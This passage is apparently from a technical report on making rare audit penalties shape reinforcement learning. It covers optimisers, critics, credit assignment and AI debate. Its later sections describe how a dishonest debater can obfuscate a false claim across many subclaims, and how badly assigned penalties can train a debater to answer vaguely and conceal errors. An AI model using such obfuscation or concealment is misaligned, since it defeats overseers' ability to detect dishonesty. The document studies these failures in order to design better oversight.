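In the counterexamples, the decay rates are fixed first, and the problem is then constructed so that Adam fails with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that practitioners instead start with a problem and tune the decay rates to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed problem, unmodified Adam converges if b1 < √b2 and b2 exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. In general, it converges to a neighbourhood of the right points, which shrinks as b2 approaches 1. A large b2 makes s change slowly, so it stays close to its average. They also prove that Adam can diverge when b2 is small.

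The threshold rises with n, the number of batches in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger b2. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best b2 was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. Using a larger b2 with smaller batches is good advice for rare penalties too, but the theorem gives little practical assurance. It requires 1 − b2 to shrink in proportion to 1/n⁵, which is 10⁻²⁰ when n = 10,000, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this power is the best possible. A reinforcement learner also has no fixed dataset. As v falls, penalties become rarer, so a b2 that was high enough at the start of training may be too low later.

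Heilman and Mohanty have since strengthened the negative result. For every fixed b1 and b2, they construct a problem on which Adam fails, with slopes of just over 2, −1 and −1, so no gradient is larger than 3. AdamW, the variant used for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Muon, a different kind of optimiser, also fail. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the problem is again chosen after the decay rates are fixed. The large gradient here is neither rare nor huge, and Adam fails because that gradient only slightly outweighs the two small ones. The loss per step is correspondingly small. The result gives designers a reason to set M well above the break-even point even when detection is frequent.

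### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) measured how heavy-tailed PPO's gradients were on eight simulated robotics tasks, with 30 random seeds each and batches of 64. Their main measure was kurtosis, which rises as outliers come to dominate. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. On the first update after collecting data, the heavy tail came from the advantages, since dividing the gradients by them removed it. Almost all of it came from negative advantages. On later updates with the same data, the probability ratios added more outliers.

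PPO's clips countered the outliers that came from the ratios but not those in the advantages. When Garg and colleagues also clipped large negative advantages, with a limit tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. They then removed all of PPO's clips and replaced the plain average of gradients with a robust average. The robust average splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradients in each block, and takes the geometric median of those averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On seven tasks, this method clearly beat PPO without clips and nearly matched standard PPO.

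None of these tasks had a rare, deliberate penalty. Garg and colleagues suspected that the negative outliers came partly from a critic that overrated some actions, which would be a good reason to suppress them. The same methods would remove a real penalty almost entirely. If the one-choice learner splits its 256 episodes into eight blocks, a penalty gives one block an average gradient of −15.6, while the other seven stay near +0.05. The median of the eight is about +0.05, so even the batch that contains the penalty pushes towards violation. Norm clipping left a gradient of −0.5 for that batch, which still pushes away from violation.

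### Spike-aware optimisers

Researchers who pre-train language models have taken the same view of large gradients. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found gradient spikes up to 1,000 times the typical size, in every kind of layer and with more than one architecture and dataset. Setting the spiking gradients to zero in the smallest model made it predict text better, so the spikes were harmful. A simulated spike affected Adam's running average of the gradient, m, for about 50 steps and its running average of the squared gradient, s, for more than 200.

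SPAM is a version of Adam that shrinks a gradient when its square exceeds 5,000 times s, meaning the gradient is more than about 71 times its usual size. It also resets m and s to zero every 500 steps and raises the learning rate gradually over the next 150 steps. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 14.66 with SPAM, 15.22 with Adam and norm clipping, and 16.13 with Adam alone.

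For rare penalties, the resets do more harm than the clipping. A clipped spike still moves the parameter by about 29 units, compared with 32 under Adam. But the next reset erases the large s that was keeping the steps from ordinary gradients small. In the tenfold example, the ordinary gradients would then move the parameter thousands of units the wrong way between spikes, instead of 93.

Raising b2 to preserve rare penalties may cause more sudden jumps in the loss, because it makes s, the running average of squared gradients, slower to respond. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces such jumps to periods when s keeps decaying while the current squared gradients rise, which makes the steps too large for the curvature of the loss. The paper reports this in small networks and in large transformers.

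### Why trainers keep the dampers

Plain gradient descent may never converge on losses whose gradients grow very quickly away from the optimum. *Stability and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Clipping* (2021) proves that clipping, combined with ordinary batching, is enough for convergence on convex (bowl-shaped) problems of this kind, however fast the gradients grow. Clipping introduces bias, but this is acceptable when training would otherwise fail to reach a solution.

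In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tasks with several turns, such as a box-pushing puzzle and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. Performance often improved early and then collapsed, with the models repeating the same stock reasoning. Once the gradient norm spiked, at around step 90 to 170 depending on the task, recovery was unlikely. The spikes may have been a symptom, since the rewards and the variety of the answers often became unstable earlier. The experiments do not show that tighter gradient clipping alone would have prevented the collapse.

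One of their remedies is to train only on the prompts whose rewards vary most between attempts, by default the top quarter. This happens to suit rare penalties, because a prompt where one attempt incurred a huge penalty would always be included. With PPO, keeping half of the prompts was enough to prevent collapse on the frozen-lake task.

I think the opposing case is right about ordinary training, where most extreme gradients are errors or accidents of sampling.

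Clipping and Adam both respond only to a gradient's size, though, which can be the same for a critic's mistake and for a deliberate penalty. A trainer who wants the penalty to count can keep both and use batches large enough to contain several penalties. Such batches rarely hit the clipping limit, and fewer Adam updates separate one spike from the next. For the one-choice learner, this takes a few thousand episodes per batch at v = 0.5 and a few hundred thousand at v = 0.005.

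## Predicting a rare penalty from earlier steps

Collecting several hundred thousand episodes for each update is an inefficient way to make a rare penalty influence training. An accurate critic could achieve this with far fewer episodes, as in the one-choice example, but it has to be trained on the same few penalties.

### From the penalty back to the violation

Suppose that a violation in the one-choice example leads to the penalty only if three mishaps follow in turn, each with probability 1/10. A violation then still leads to the penalty of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Following another car too closely is roughly similar, because a crash requires the car ahead to brake hard, the driver behind to react late, and the road to be slippery.

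A critic commonly learns its prediction V(s) for each situation s by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step it computes the TD error, which is the one-step advantage described earlier with discounting added:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. It then changes V(s) by a small fraction of δ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the actual rewards of complete episodes and so has to wait for each episode to end.

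With γ = 1, these are the correct predictions, leaving out the 0.2 that the learner has already received:

| Situation | Chance of the penalty | Correct prediction | TD error if the next mishap happens | TD error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the violation | 1 in 1,000 | −1 | −9 | +1 |
| After one mishap | 1 in 100 | −10 | −90 | +10 |
| After two mishaps | 1 in 10 | −100 | −900 | +100 |

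The correct prediction before the choice is still −0.4, so the violation itself has a TD error of 0.2 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.4.

A critic whose predictions start at zero takes a long time to reach these values. If each update changes a prediction by 1% of the TD error, the first penalty lowers the prediction after two mishaps to −10. The next episode with two mishaps lowers the prediction after one mishap to about −0.1, and a further episode lowers the prediction after the violation to about −0.001. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct such an error grows exponentially with the number of delay steps.

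### How a late penalty shrinks

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces this dependence on the critic by adding later TD errors to the advantage of an earlier step. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the advantage at step t as

Aₜ = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

They write κ as λ, which is also the usual symbol for a Lagrange multiplier. When κ = 0, only the immediate TD error counts. When κ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted rewards minus the prediction at step t.

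In the chain of mishaps, with a correct critic and γ = 1, the violation has an advantage of −0.4 at κ = 0, even when the episode ends in the penalty. In such an episode, the advantage is −862 at κ = 0.95 and −999.4 at κ = 1, so a typical κ removes little of the noise over a chain this short.

When the penalty comes much later than the violation, the part that reaches the violation can be close to zero. The next table shows how much of the expected penalty of 1 reaches the violation on average, with γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95.

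| Steps from violation to penalty | Correct critic | Critic that always predicts zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.000005 |

The gain of 0.2 is immediate, so it doesn't shrink. If the critic always predicts zero, training encourages violations when the penalty comes more than 26 steps later. Even with a correct critic, training encourages them when the delay exceeds 160 steps. A designer could try to compensate by raising M, but for a 100-step delay and a critic that predicts zero, M would have to exceed about 92,000, and the trainer's reward clipping would remove the increase.

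The two columns differ because, as Schulman and colleagues explain, discounting biases the policy gradient even when the critic is accurate, whereas a κ below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. Their simulated two-legged robot walked best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and κ between 0.96 and 0.99. Those settings are a poor guide for a penalty at the end of a long transcript, because the robot earned reward for forward speed at every step and falling over ended the episode, so a bad action usually had quick consequences. Setting γ and κ to 1 avoids the shrinkage but brings back the full noise of the penalty.

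### Estimating rare events from short transitions

TD learning can be very efficient at predicting rare events, under conditions that Cheng and Weare (2024) give in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. They study least-squares TD learning (LSTD), which counts how often each state follows each other state, then solves the equations for all the predictions at once.

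In the chain of mishaps, estimating the chance of a penalty by direct averaging over N violations gives a relative variance of 999/N. If the trainer can instead start the process in any of the three situations and observes N single steps, divided equally among them, LSTD has a relative variance of about 81/N. It estimates the three probabilities of 1/10 separately and multiplies them. With six mishaps in the chain, the penalty becomes a one-in-a-million event, and the relative variance is about 1,000,000/N for direct averaging and about 324/N for LSTD.

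Cheng and Weare prove a general version for chains with n states. The relative variance of LSTD grows no faster than n³, even where that of direct averaging grows exponentially with n. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The data must include starts from every state, each with a probability of at least some constant divided by n.
- Reasonably likely transitions must connect the states, so that a path of such transitions leads from any state to any other and to the disaster. "Reasonably likely" means above a threshold that stays fixed as n grows.
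- Long jumps across this network must become rapidly less likely with distance.

The tests used chains of n = 20, 40 and 80 states. Each chain had three regions that the process takes exponentially long to leave, one at each end and one in the middle. One task was to estimate the chance of reaching one end before the other, which is exponentially small when the process starts close to the other end. LSTD's relative error grew more slowly than n³, while that of direct averaging grew exponentially. However, when the starting states followed the chain's natural distribution, LSTD's error also grew exponentially. At 80 states it usually produced no estimate, because there was too little data on some states.

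The condition on starts is the hardest for a reinforcement learner to meet. If every episode of the mishap chain begins with the violation, only a tenth reach the second situation and a hundredth reach the third. LSTD multiplies the three observed fractions, and the intermediate counts cancel, leaving the number of penalties divided by the number of violations. This is the same estimate as direct averaging, so its relative variance is also 999/N. With natural data, TD learning has an advantage over direct averaging only where different histories pass through the same states, as when compliant drivers sometimes also end up on a slippery road behind a braking car.

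The theorem also covers only a fixed policy and a finite table of states, not a neural network. Cheng and Weare warn that ordinary online TD learning, which updates after each step as most critics do, converges very slowly when the event is rare. An overseer could still use the result to design training data by starting simulated episodes from dangerous intermediate situations.

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) do something similar with a neural network, called a critic, that predicts the probability that a robot reaches its goal before it fails. The training target is 1 at the goal, 0 at a failure, and the critic's own prediction for the next state everywhere else. They start training runs from randomly sampled states. On systems as complex as a simulated hopping robot, they report more accurate results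 than methods that assume worst-case disturbances. Their method assumes that every run eventually ends in success or failure, because otherwise several sets of predictions can satisfy the equations.

### A critic that has seen almost no penalties

If the training data contains no penalties, a critic that never predicts one fits it perfectly. Its TD errors are zero, so the training statistics don't show that anything is missing. When a penalty does occur, the whole −1,000 appears as TD error at the last step, and GAE passes only a reduced share of it back to earlier steps.

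After only a few penalties, the critic's predictions are still erratic. Suppose the critic learns directly from the outcome of each violation and changes its prediction by 1% of the error. A penalty of −1,000 lowers the prediction from about 0 to −10, and each unpenalised violation then raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 0. After about 390 violations the prediction is above −0.2, too weak to outweigh the gain from a violation. If penalties come every 1,000 violations, the prediction is far too low at first and then close to 0 for the last 600 or so. It has the correct average of −1 over time, but it is rarely close to that value.

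A smaller step size makes the critic's estimates vary less. The formula that Arjona-Medina and colleagues give for the variance of a running average implies a long-run standard deviation of 2.2 with steps of 1% and 0.22 with steps of 0.01%. But with the smaller steps, the critic needs on the order of 10,000 violations to learn, and the policy is likely to change during that time.

A wrong critic can do more harm than a noisy one. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examined a learner whose reward jumped when its bid passed a threshold. Bids just above the threshold were worth about 15 and bids below it about 10, but the critic ranked them the other way round. The paper notes that smaller updates may not prevent the resulting failure, because they still move the policy in the wrong direction. This diagnosis comes from a single training run.

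### Why a random audit is harder to predict

In the mishap chain, trouble builds up visibly before the penalty, but nothing in the transcript predicts whether a random audit will happen. The correct prediction after a violation is therefore −1 at every step until the end, when the TD error is −999 if the audit happens and +1 if it doesn't. No intermediate situation has a risk of 1/100 or 1/10, so LSTD has to estimate a single probability of 1/1000 from audit outcomes and does no better than direct averaging.

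The critic can learn only this average. That is all the policy needs, but learning it takes thousands of violations.

The overseer could shorten this by using its knowledge of which episodes it audited. An unpenalised episode that nobody audited provides no evidence of compliance. A trainer could fit a predictor to the audited episodes alone, multiply its predicted chance of a violation in each episode by the audit rate and by M, and subtract the result from that episode's reward. If audits detect every violation, a few audited examples are enough to fit the predictor in the one-choice case. For real transcripts, the predictor would have to detect violations from the text, which is much of the auditor's job, and the policy might learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

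### Return redistribution

RUDDER replaces a reward at the end of an episode with rewards at the steps that made it likely. A recurrent network called an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, reads the episode and predicts its final return after every step. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction:

hₜ = g(steps 0 to t) − g(steps 0 to t − 1).

A final correction adds whatever the network failed to predict, so the new rewards add up to the original total in every episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same, assuming γ = 1. If the outcome is either success or failure, the ideal new reward is the change in the probability of success.

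In a penalised episode of the mishap chain, a perfect predictor would assign −0.8 to the violation and −9, −90 and −900 to the three mishaps, for a total of −999.8. With a random audit, it would still assign −0.8 to the violation, but the other −999 would go into the final correction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that early in training nobody can tell the predictor's errors from true randomness in the reward. In some experiments, they spread the correction evenly over the episode. In an episode of 100 steps, a penalised audit would then add about −10 to every step, including the harmless ones.

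The RUDDER paper tests its method on a grid with a time bomb. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, but an agent that has visited the bomb receives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability 0.5. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo and TD methods at every delay, and its lead over TD learning grew exponentially with the delay. The benefit was smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER beat a PPO baseline on final score in 29 games and lost in 23. The clearest gains were in games with long delays, such as Bowling. The paper warns that redistribution can also create spurious rewards.

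None of these tests involved a one-in-a-thousand outcome. RUDDER stores episodes with surprising returns in a buffer and trains more often on those it predicts badly, which would keep a penalised episode from being forgotten. But if penalised episodes make up a tenth of the violations it trains on, the predictor will learn an average penalty of about −100 per violation instead of −1, unless the trainer corrects for the oversampling. The method also needs returns that vary. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes an implementation that doesn't start training the predictor until it has seen more than one distinct return. If only the penalty made returns vary, training couldn't start until the first penalty occurred.

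### Redistributing costs in recorded data

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) applies the idea to safety costs. Training is offline, so it uses only a fixed set of recorded episodes. A supervisor stops each episode at its first unsafe step, so an unsafe episode has a cost of 1 at the end and a safe one has none. An LSTM learns to predict this cost from the steps so far. The change in its prediction at each step becomes that step's cost, again with a final correction. A constrained learner, which adjusts a multiplier on cost, then trains on the episodes with these new costs.

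Their invariance theorem follows from the correction, which makes the new costs add up to the old total in every episode. Every policy therefore has the same average cost as before, so the same policies meet the cost limit and the best of them is the same, even if the LSTM predicts badly. However, the proof doesn't discount costs, whereas the paper defines the constraint with a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37, but it would count as 1 if redistribution moved it to the start. The invariance is therefore exact only without discounting. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy.

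The experiments used 5,000 recorded episodes for each of two tasks, simulated highway driving and a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard. Gelo and colleagues report that redistribution cut violations roughly fivefold. On the highway task, the learner trained with redistributed costs earned a return that did not differ significantly from that of a learner that ignored safety (p = 0.35), though with a handful of training runs the test could easily have missed a real loss. The critic trained on the original costs predicted danger only at the final unsafe position, while the predictions of the one trained on redistributed costs rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

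Violations were common in these recordings because the policies that produced the data ignored safety and often collided. The labels were sparse only in that each unsafe episode had one. If violations had occurred once in 2,000 episodes, the 5,000 recordings would have contained two or three, far too few to train the LSTM. Gelo and colleagues also caution that their method finds situations that statistically precede a violation, which may not be the actions that caused it. If a long written argument contained a dishonest claim, the method could therefore blame a step that often precedes such claims instead of the step that led to this one.

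They flipped the safety labels of a random 20% of episodes, and their method performed better than the alternatives. An audit that catches one violation in 1,000 produces a much more severe kind of label noise, since it marks 99.9% of violating episodes as safe. An LSTM trained on those labels would at best predict a cost of 0.001 for a violation, and would need thousands of violations to distinguish that from zero.

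## Finding the flawed step in a multi-turn argument

An auditor who can identify the dishonest step in a transcript can point it out in one remark, whereas an LSTM would need thousands of violations to infer it. In a long argument, though, perhaps nobody can identify that step.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise answers that people can't check directly. Two AI debaters argue about an answer in front of a judge, and the trainer rewards the winner. In the recursive form, one debater supports its answer with several smaller claims and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater then breaks that claim down further, and so on until the judge can settle what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The opponent disputes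 what one function returns, then a single library call inside it, and finally which version of the library is in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code, but the method works only if the opponent can find the weak claim.

### Errors that neither debater can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions, with judges who found the physics hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very difficult to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of the many steps are flawed. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long honest argument.

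Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have factors although nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater defends each of them in the same way, with a new statement each time, and exactly one of the final claims is always false.

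After ten rounds of this there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one, so q can be as low as in the one-choice example even if an overseer audits every transcript.

Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so it is unclear how often obfuscation would succeed. But the honest arguments were hard to judge too. In two that were partly expanded, with about 30 claims each, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence.

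### One penalty for twenty turns

Suppose an AI debater writes an argument over 20 turns. In turn 13 it makes a false claim in half of its transcripts, with the same g, q and M as before. In each of the other 19 turns, it does something harmless half of the time, such as restating the opponent's point. When an audit catches the false claim, the trainer subtracts 1,000 from the reward for the whole transcript.

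REINFORCE then pushes down the false claim and each of the 19 harmless choices by the same amount, 499.9. This makes the relative variance of the whole gradient 20 times larger, about 62,000 instead of 3,100. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, notes that GRPO also gives every token in a transcript the same advantage. Agents' transcripts now often have 10 to 100 turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

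The pushes on a harmless habit eventually cancel out, because half of the penalised transcripts contain it and half don't. The many unpenalised transcripts show how common the habit is in general, but penalised ones are needed to tell whether it is more common when something is wrong. After n penalties, the typical net push on a habit is 1/√n of the push on the false claim. That is about a third after 10 penalties and a tenth after 100, which take 200,000 transcripts to collect. Looking for the one choice that all penalised transcripts share would usually rule out all 19 habits after 10 penalties, or 20,000 transcripts. Neither method can distinguish the false claim from a habit that always accompanies it.

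Meanwhile, the first penalty may do lasting damage. With η = 0.01 and no clipping, it nearly eliminates the false claim, as in the one-choice example, along with every habit that the debater happened to follow in that transcript. Ordinary training needs about 160,000 transcripts to restore a habit to 50% if it adds 0.1 to the average reward, and has no tendency to restore habits that don't affect reward.

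Some dishonest arguments have no single false claim that stands out like this. Two harder cases are useful for comparing the methods:

- **An ambiguous term.** Turn 4 calls a drug "safe" in a loose sense and turn 13 relies on a strict sense. Either turn is harmless alone, but together they mislead. The debater does each with probability 1/2.
- **A late exposure.** Turn 5 gives a false figure, and turn 16, an answer to the opponent's question, reveals that it is false.

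### Naming or scoring the step

The simplest method is for the auditor to name the first wrong step. The trainer then applies the penalty to that turn only, which brings the relative variance back down to about 3,100. This requires some extra reading for one transcript in 2,000. The method doesn't reduce the number of penalties needed to teach the debater about turn 13, and it fails for an obfuscated argument, where the auditor can't name the step.

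In the example with the ambiguous term, no single turn is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their debates, so they let debaters also dispute which answer is better given everything claimed so far. An auditor could similarly identify the inference that joins the two turns. The penalty would then go to turn 13, where the debater could still have kept to the loose sense. In the example where the error is exposed late, the auditor has to trace the contradiction in turn 16 back to turn 5.

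A process reward model scores every step automatically, but training one requires labelled steps, which are expensive if people write the labels. Zhang describes a cheaper procedure, Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Once the model is trained on these labels, the overseer can score every transcript instead of only the audited ones. Another method in the survey, SPRO, needs no separate reward model. It removes each step in turn and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Training with SPRO was reportedly 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO.

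Averaging the scores of all turns can hide a false claim. If 19 turns score 0.95 and the false claim scores 0.1, the average is 0.91, and padding the argument with 20 more turns that score 0.95 raises it to 0.93. PURE, also in the survey, uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead, so padding doesn't help.

Neither the average nor the minimum step score exposes an obfuscated argument. If exactly one of 20 steps is false and nobody knows which, each step correctly scores 0.95, so the average and the minimum are also 0.95, even though the conclusion is certainly unsupported. Multiplying the scores as if the steps were independent gives 36%, which is still too high. Barnes and Christiano propose having debaters state the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. The twentieth step then gets a probability of zero, because if the first 19 are true, it must be the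 false one. Step scorers that judge each turn separately would also accept both uses of "safe".

### Resampling the argument

A trainer can also rewind the argument to an earlier point and let the debater finish it again. VinePPO, which Zhang describes, estimates the value of each point by averaging the rewards of several continuations, instead of using a learned critic. It did better than the PPO baselines in the same study on two sets of mathematics problems. The computation it needs is proportional to the number of points multiplied by the number of continuations from each.

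In the 20-turn argument, half of the continuations from before turn 13 contain the false claim, and all of those from after it do. Sampling eight continuations from each turn gives 160, and the overseer has to audit each one thoroughly. A binary search, as in OmegaPRM, needs only five points and 40 continuations. If the overseer relied on the usual one-in-a-thousand detection rate instead, the chance of a penalty would rise from 1/2000 to 1/1000 at turn 13, and it would take about 24,000 continuations from each side of the turn for that difference to equal two standard errors.

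Zhang proves that such a comparison is unbiased if the trainer restores the exact state before the turn and treats both versions identically afterwards. Zhang also proves, using a case like the following, that even the sign of a step's credit can be impossible to determine from text, actions and rewards alone. Suppose a debater bluffs only when it has noticed something the transcript doesn't record, and it never incurs a penalty. The bluffs may have protected it or been needless risks, and the transcripts fit both explanations equally well.

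With the ambiguous term, the chance of a misleading argument is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after turn 4 uses the loose sense, and 1 after turn 13 uses the strict one. Resampling therefore assigns 0.25 of the blame to turn 4 and 0.5 to turn 13. The Shapley value, which averages a turn's contribution over every order in which the turns could be added, divides the blame more fairly, giving 0.375 to each. SCAR, another method in the survey, uses Shapley values but approximates them by sampling, because 20 turns have about a million possible subsets. The unequal split is good enough for training, because the debater can see turn 4 when it writes turn 13 and can learn to keep to one meaning.

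### Hindsight and comparison with similar turns

Hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. For an action u after history h, with outcome r, the ratio is

P(u | h, r) / π(u | h) = P(r | h, u) / P(r | h),

by Bayes' rule. When the outcome is a penalty, the false claim has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and a harmless habit has a ratio of 1, so the method separates them cleanly. When the outcome is no penalty, the false claim's ratio is 0.9995. Unpenalised transcripts therefore reveal almost nothing, and the trainer has to estimate the useful ratio from the same few penalties. In the ambiguous case, both turns have a ratio of 2.

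Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, combine hindsight with resampling to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each turn, they measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. They return to the points just before the largest drops in this probability, try alternative turns, and run one alternative to the end. Because this favours promising alternatives, they give these alternatives less weight when computing each turn's advantage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on questions that need several searches was 50.3%, against 48.4% for a method that branches where the model is uncertain and 48.0% for GRPO. Training took 11% longer than with the uncertainty-based method.

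The gain over the uncertainty-based method is modest compared with the standard deviation of 1.3 points over three training runs. It also depended on both choosing branch points by hindsight and using the matching credit rule. Without that rule, choosing by hindsight did worse than choosing by uncertainty in a single-run comparison with a smaller model. The main obstacle to using the method for debate is that it needs a reference answer, and an overseer who had one would have little need of a debate.

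An alternative that needs less computation compares each turn with turns taken in similar situations. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes eight attempts at the same task. The baseline for a turn is the average later reward across the attempts, weighted by how closely the text of each situation matches. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 94.5% of simulated household tasks, compared with 79.8% with GRPO. In a test with a smaller model, the method added only about 1% to training time.

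This method handles rare penalties badly. Each attempt is included in its own baseline and supplies most of the weight if its situation is unusual. Without discounting, a penalty of 1,000 in one of eight attempts gives a turn a step-level advantage of −875 if its situation is the same in all eight, but only about −45 if its similarity to the other seven is 0.5. The opening turns of an argument, which look alike in every attempt, would therefore get the most blame. The method also treats a failure among mostly successful attempts as probable noise and reduces its weight, though only by about 1% at the paper's settings.

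### Turn-level critics

A critic that predicts reward at the start of each turn can give credit to turns without rerunning them. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic to make predictions for each turn and each token. The turn's advantage sets the overall credit for the response. The token advantages, with their mean over the response subtracted, adjust how that credit is spread across tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 95.5% of household tasks, against 94.3% for a critic that worked only on whole turns and 77.6% for GRPO. On a simulated shopping site, it reached 76.0%, against 66.1% for GRPO.

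Because the critic kept only two of the language model's 28 layers, it took about 4% of the time of a training step on these two tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A full-depth critic took over 25%, and the agents did worse with it. When Chen and colleagues added the token advantages without centring them, success on the shopping site fell from 72.8% to 55.0%.

Success was common on all of these benchmarks, but not so common that the critic lacked failures to learn from. A critic that has seen almost no penalties predicts none, so the discounting determines how much of the penalty each turn receives. With the turn-level settings in *VETTA*, the last turn of the 20-turn argument, an innocent closing remark, would receive the full penalty. Turn 13, which contains the false claim, would receive 49% of it, and turn 1 would receive 14%.

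### Learning to hide the error

Penalising a turn that didn't contain the error mostly discourages useful behaviour, but if that turn exposed the error, the penalty teaches the debater to conceal errors.

In the late-exposure case, suppose that after giving the false figure the debater answers the opponent's question clearly half of the time and vaguely otherwise. An audit catches the error with probability 1/2 after a clear answer and 1/1000 after a vague one, so the expected penalties are 500 and 1. A perfectly accurate critic therefore gives the clear answer an advantage of about −250 and the vague one about +250. If the debater states the false figure in half of its transcripts, the critic gives that step an advantage of about −125. Training therefore discourages answering clearly twice as strongly as it discourages giving the false figure. Once the debater always answers vaguely, the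 expected penalty for the false figure falls from about 250 to 1.

Better credit assignment would not prevent this, because the clear answer makes the penalty more likely. Resampling and hindsight ratios also measure a turn's effect on the outcome, so they would count against the clear answer too. If an auditor traces the error to turn 5 and the trainer penalises only that turn, training would not directly reward the vague answer, as penalising the whole transcript would.

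Barnes and Christiano's debate rules address evasive answers in another way. The rules let the opponent later question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. A dishonest debater must either commit to the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

### Prover–estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent of an obfuscated argument has to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes that requirement. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim, and in the last round the judge's verdict replaces the estimate.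 In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and it loses the same amount if it didn't.

In the 20-step argument, one step is false and neither side can locate it. The estimator gives each step a 95% chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and claims the estimate is too low, it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so the dishonest argument earns nothing on average even though nobody has found the flaw. The estimator can also give a joint distribution in which exactly one step is always false, which makes its 95% probability for each step consistent with its probability of zero for the conclusion.

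Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, an estimator with comparable computing effort can keep the prover's average reward low. The computing effort the proof requires grows as w·2^(3w), where w is the number of subclaims per round. This is 128 for w = 2 but about 2 × 10¹⁹ for w = 20, so the debaters would have to repeatedly split the argument in half.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition.) If two-thirds of many studies favour a drug, the majority verdict has ρ = 4. A claim that requires two subclaims to both be true has ρ = 2. After d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward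 of only 1/ρ^(d+1), while a single round can give a reward of up to 1. Repeatedly halving a 20-step proof takes five levels, so with ρ = 2 the guaranteed reward is 1/64. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, and its work grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, a factor of at least 4,096, so reading all 20 steps would be easier.

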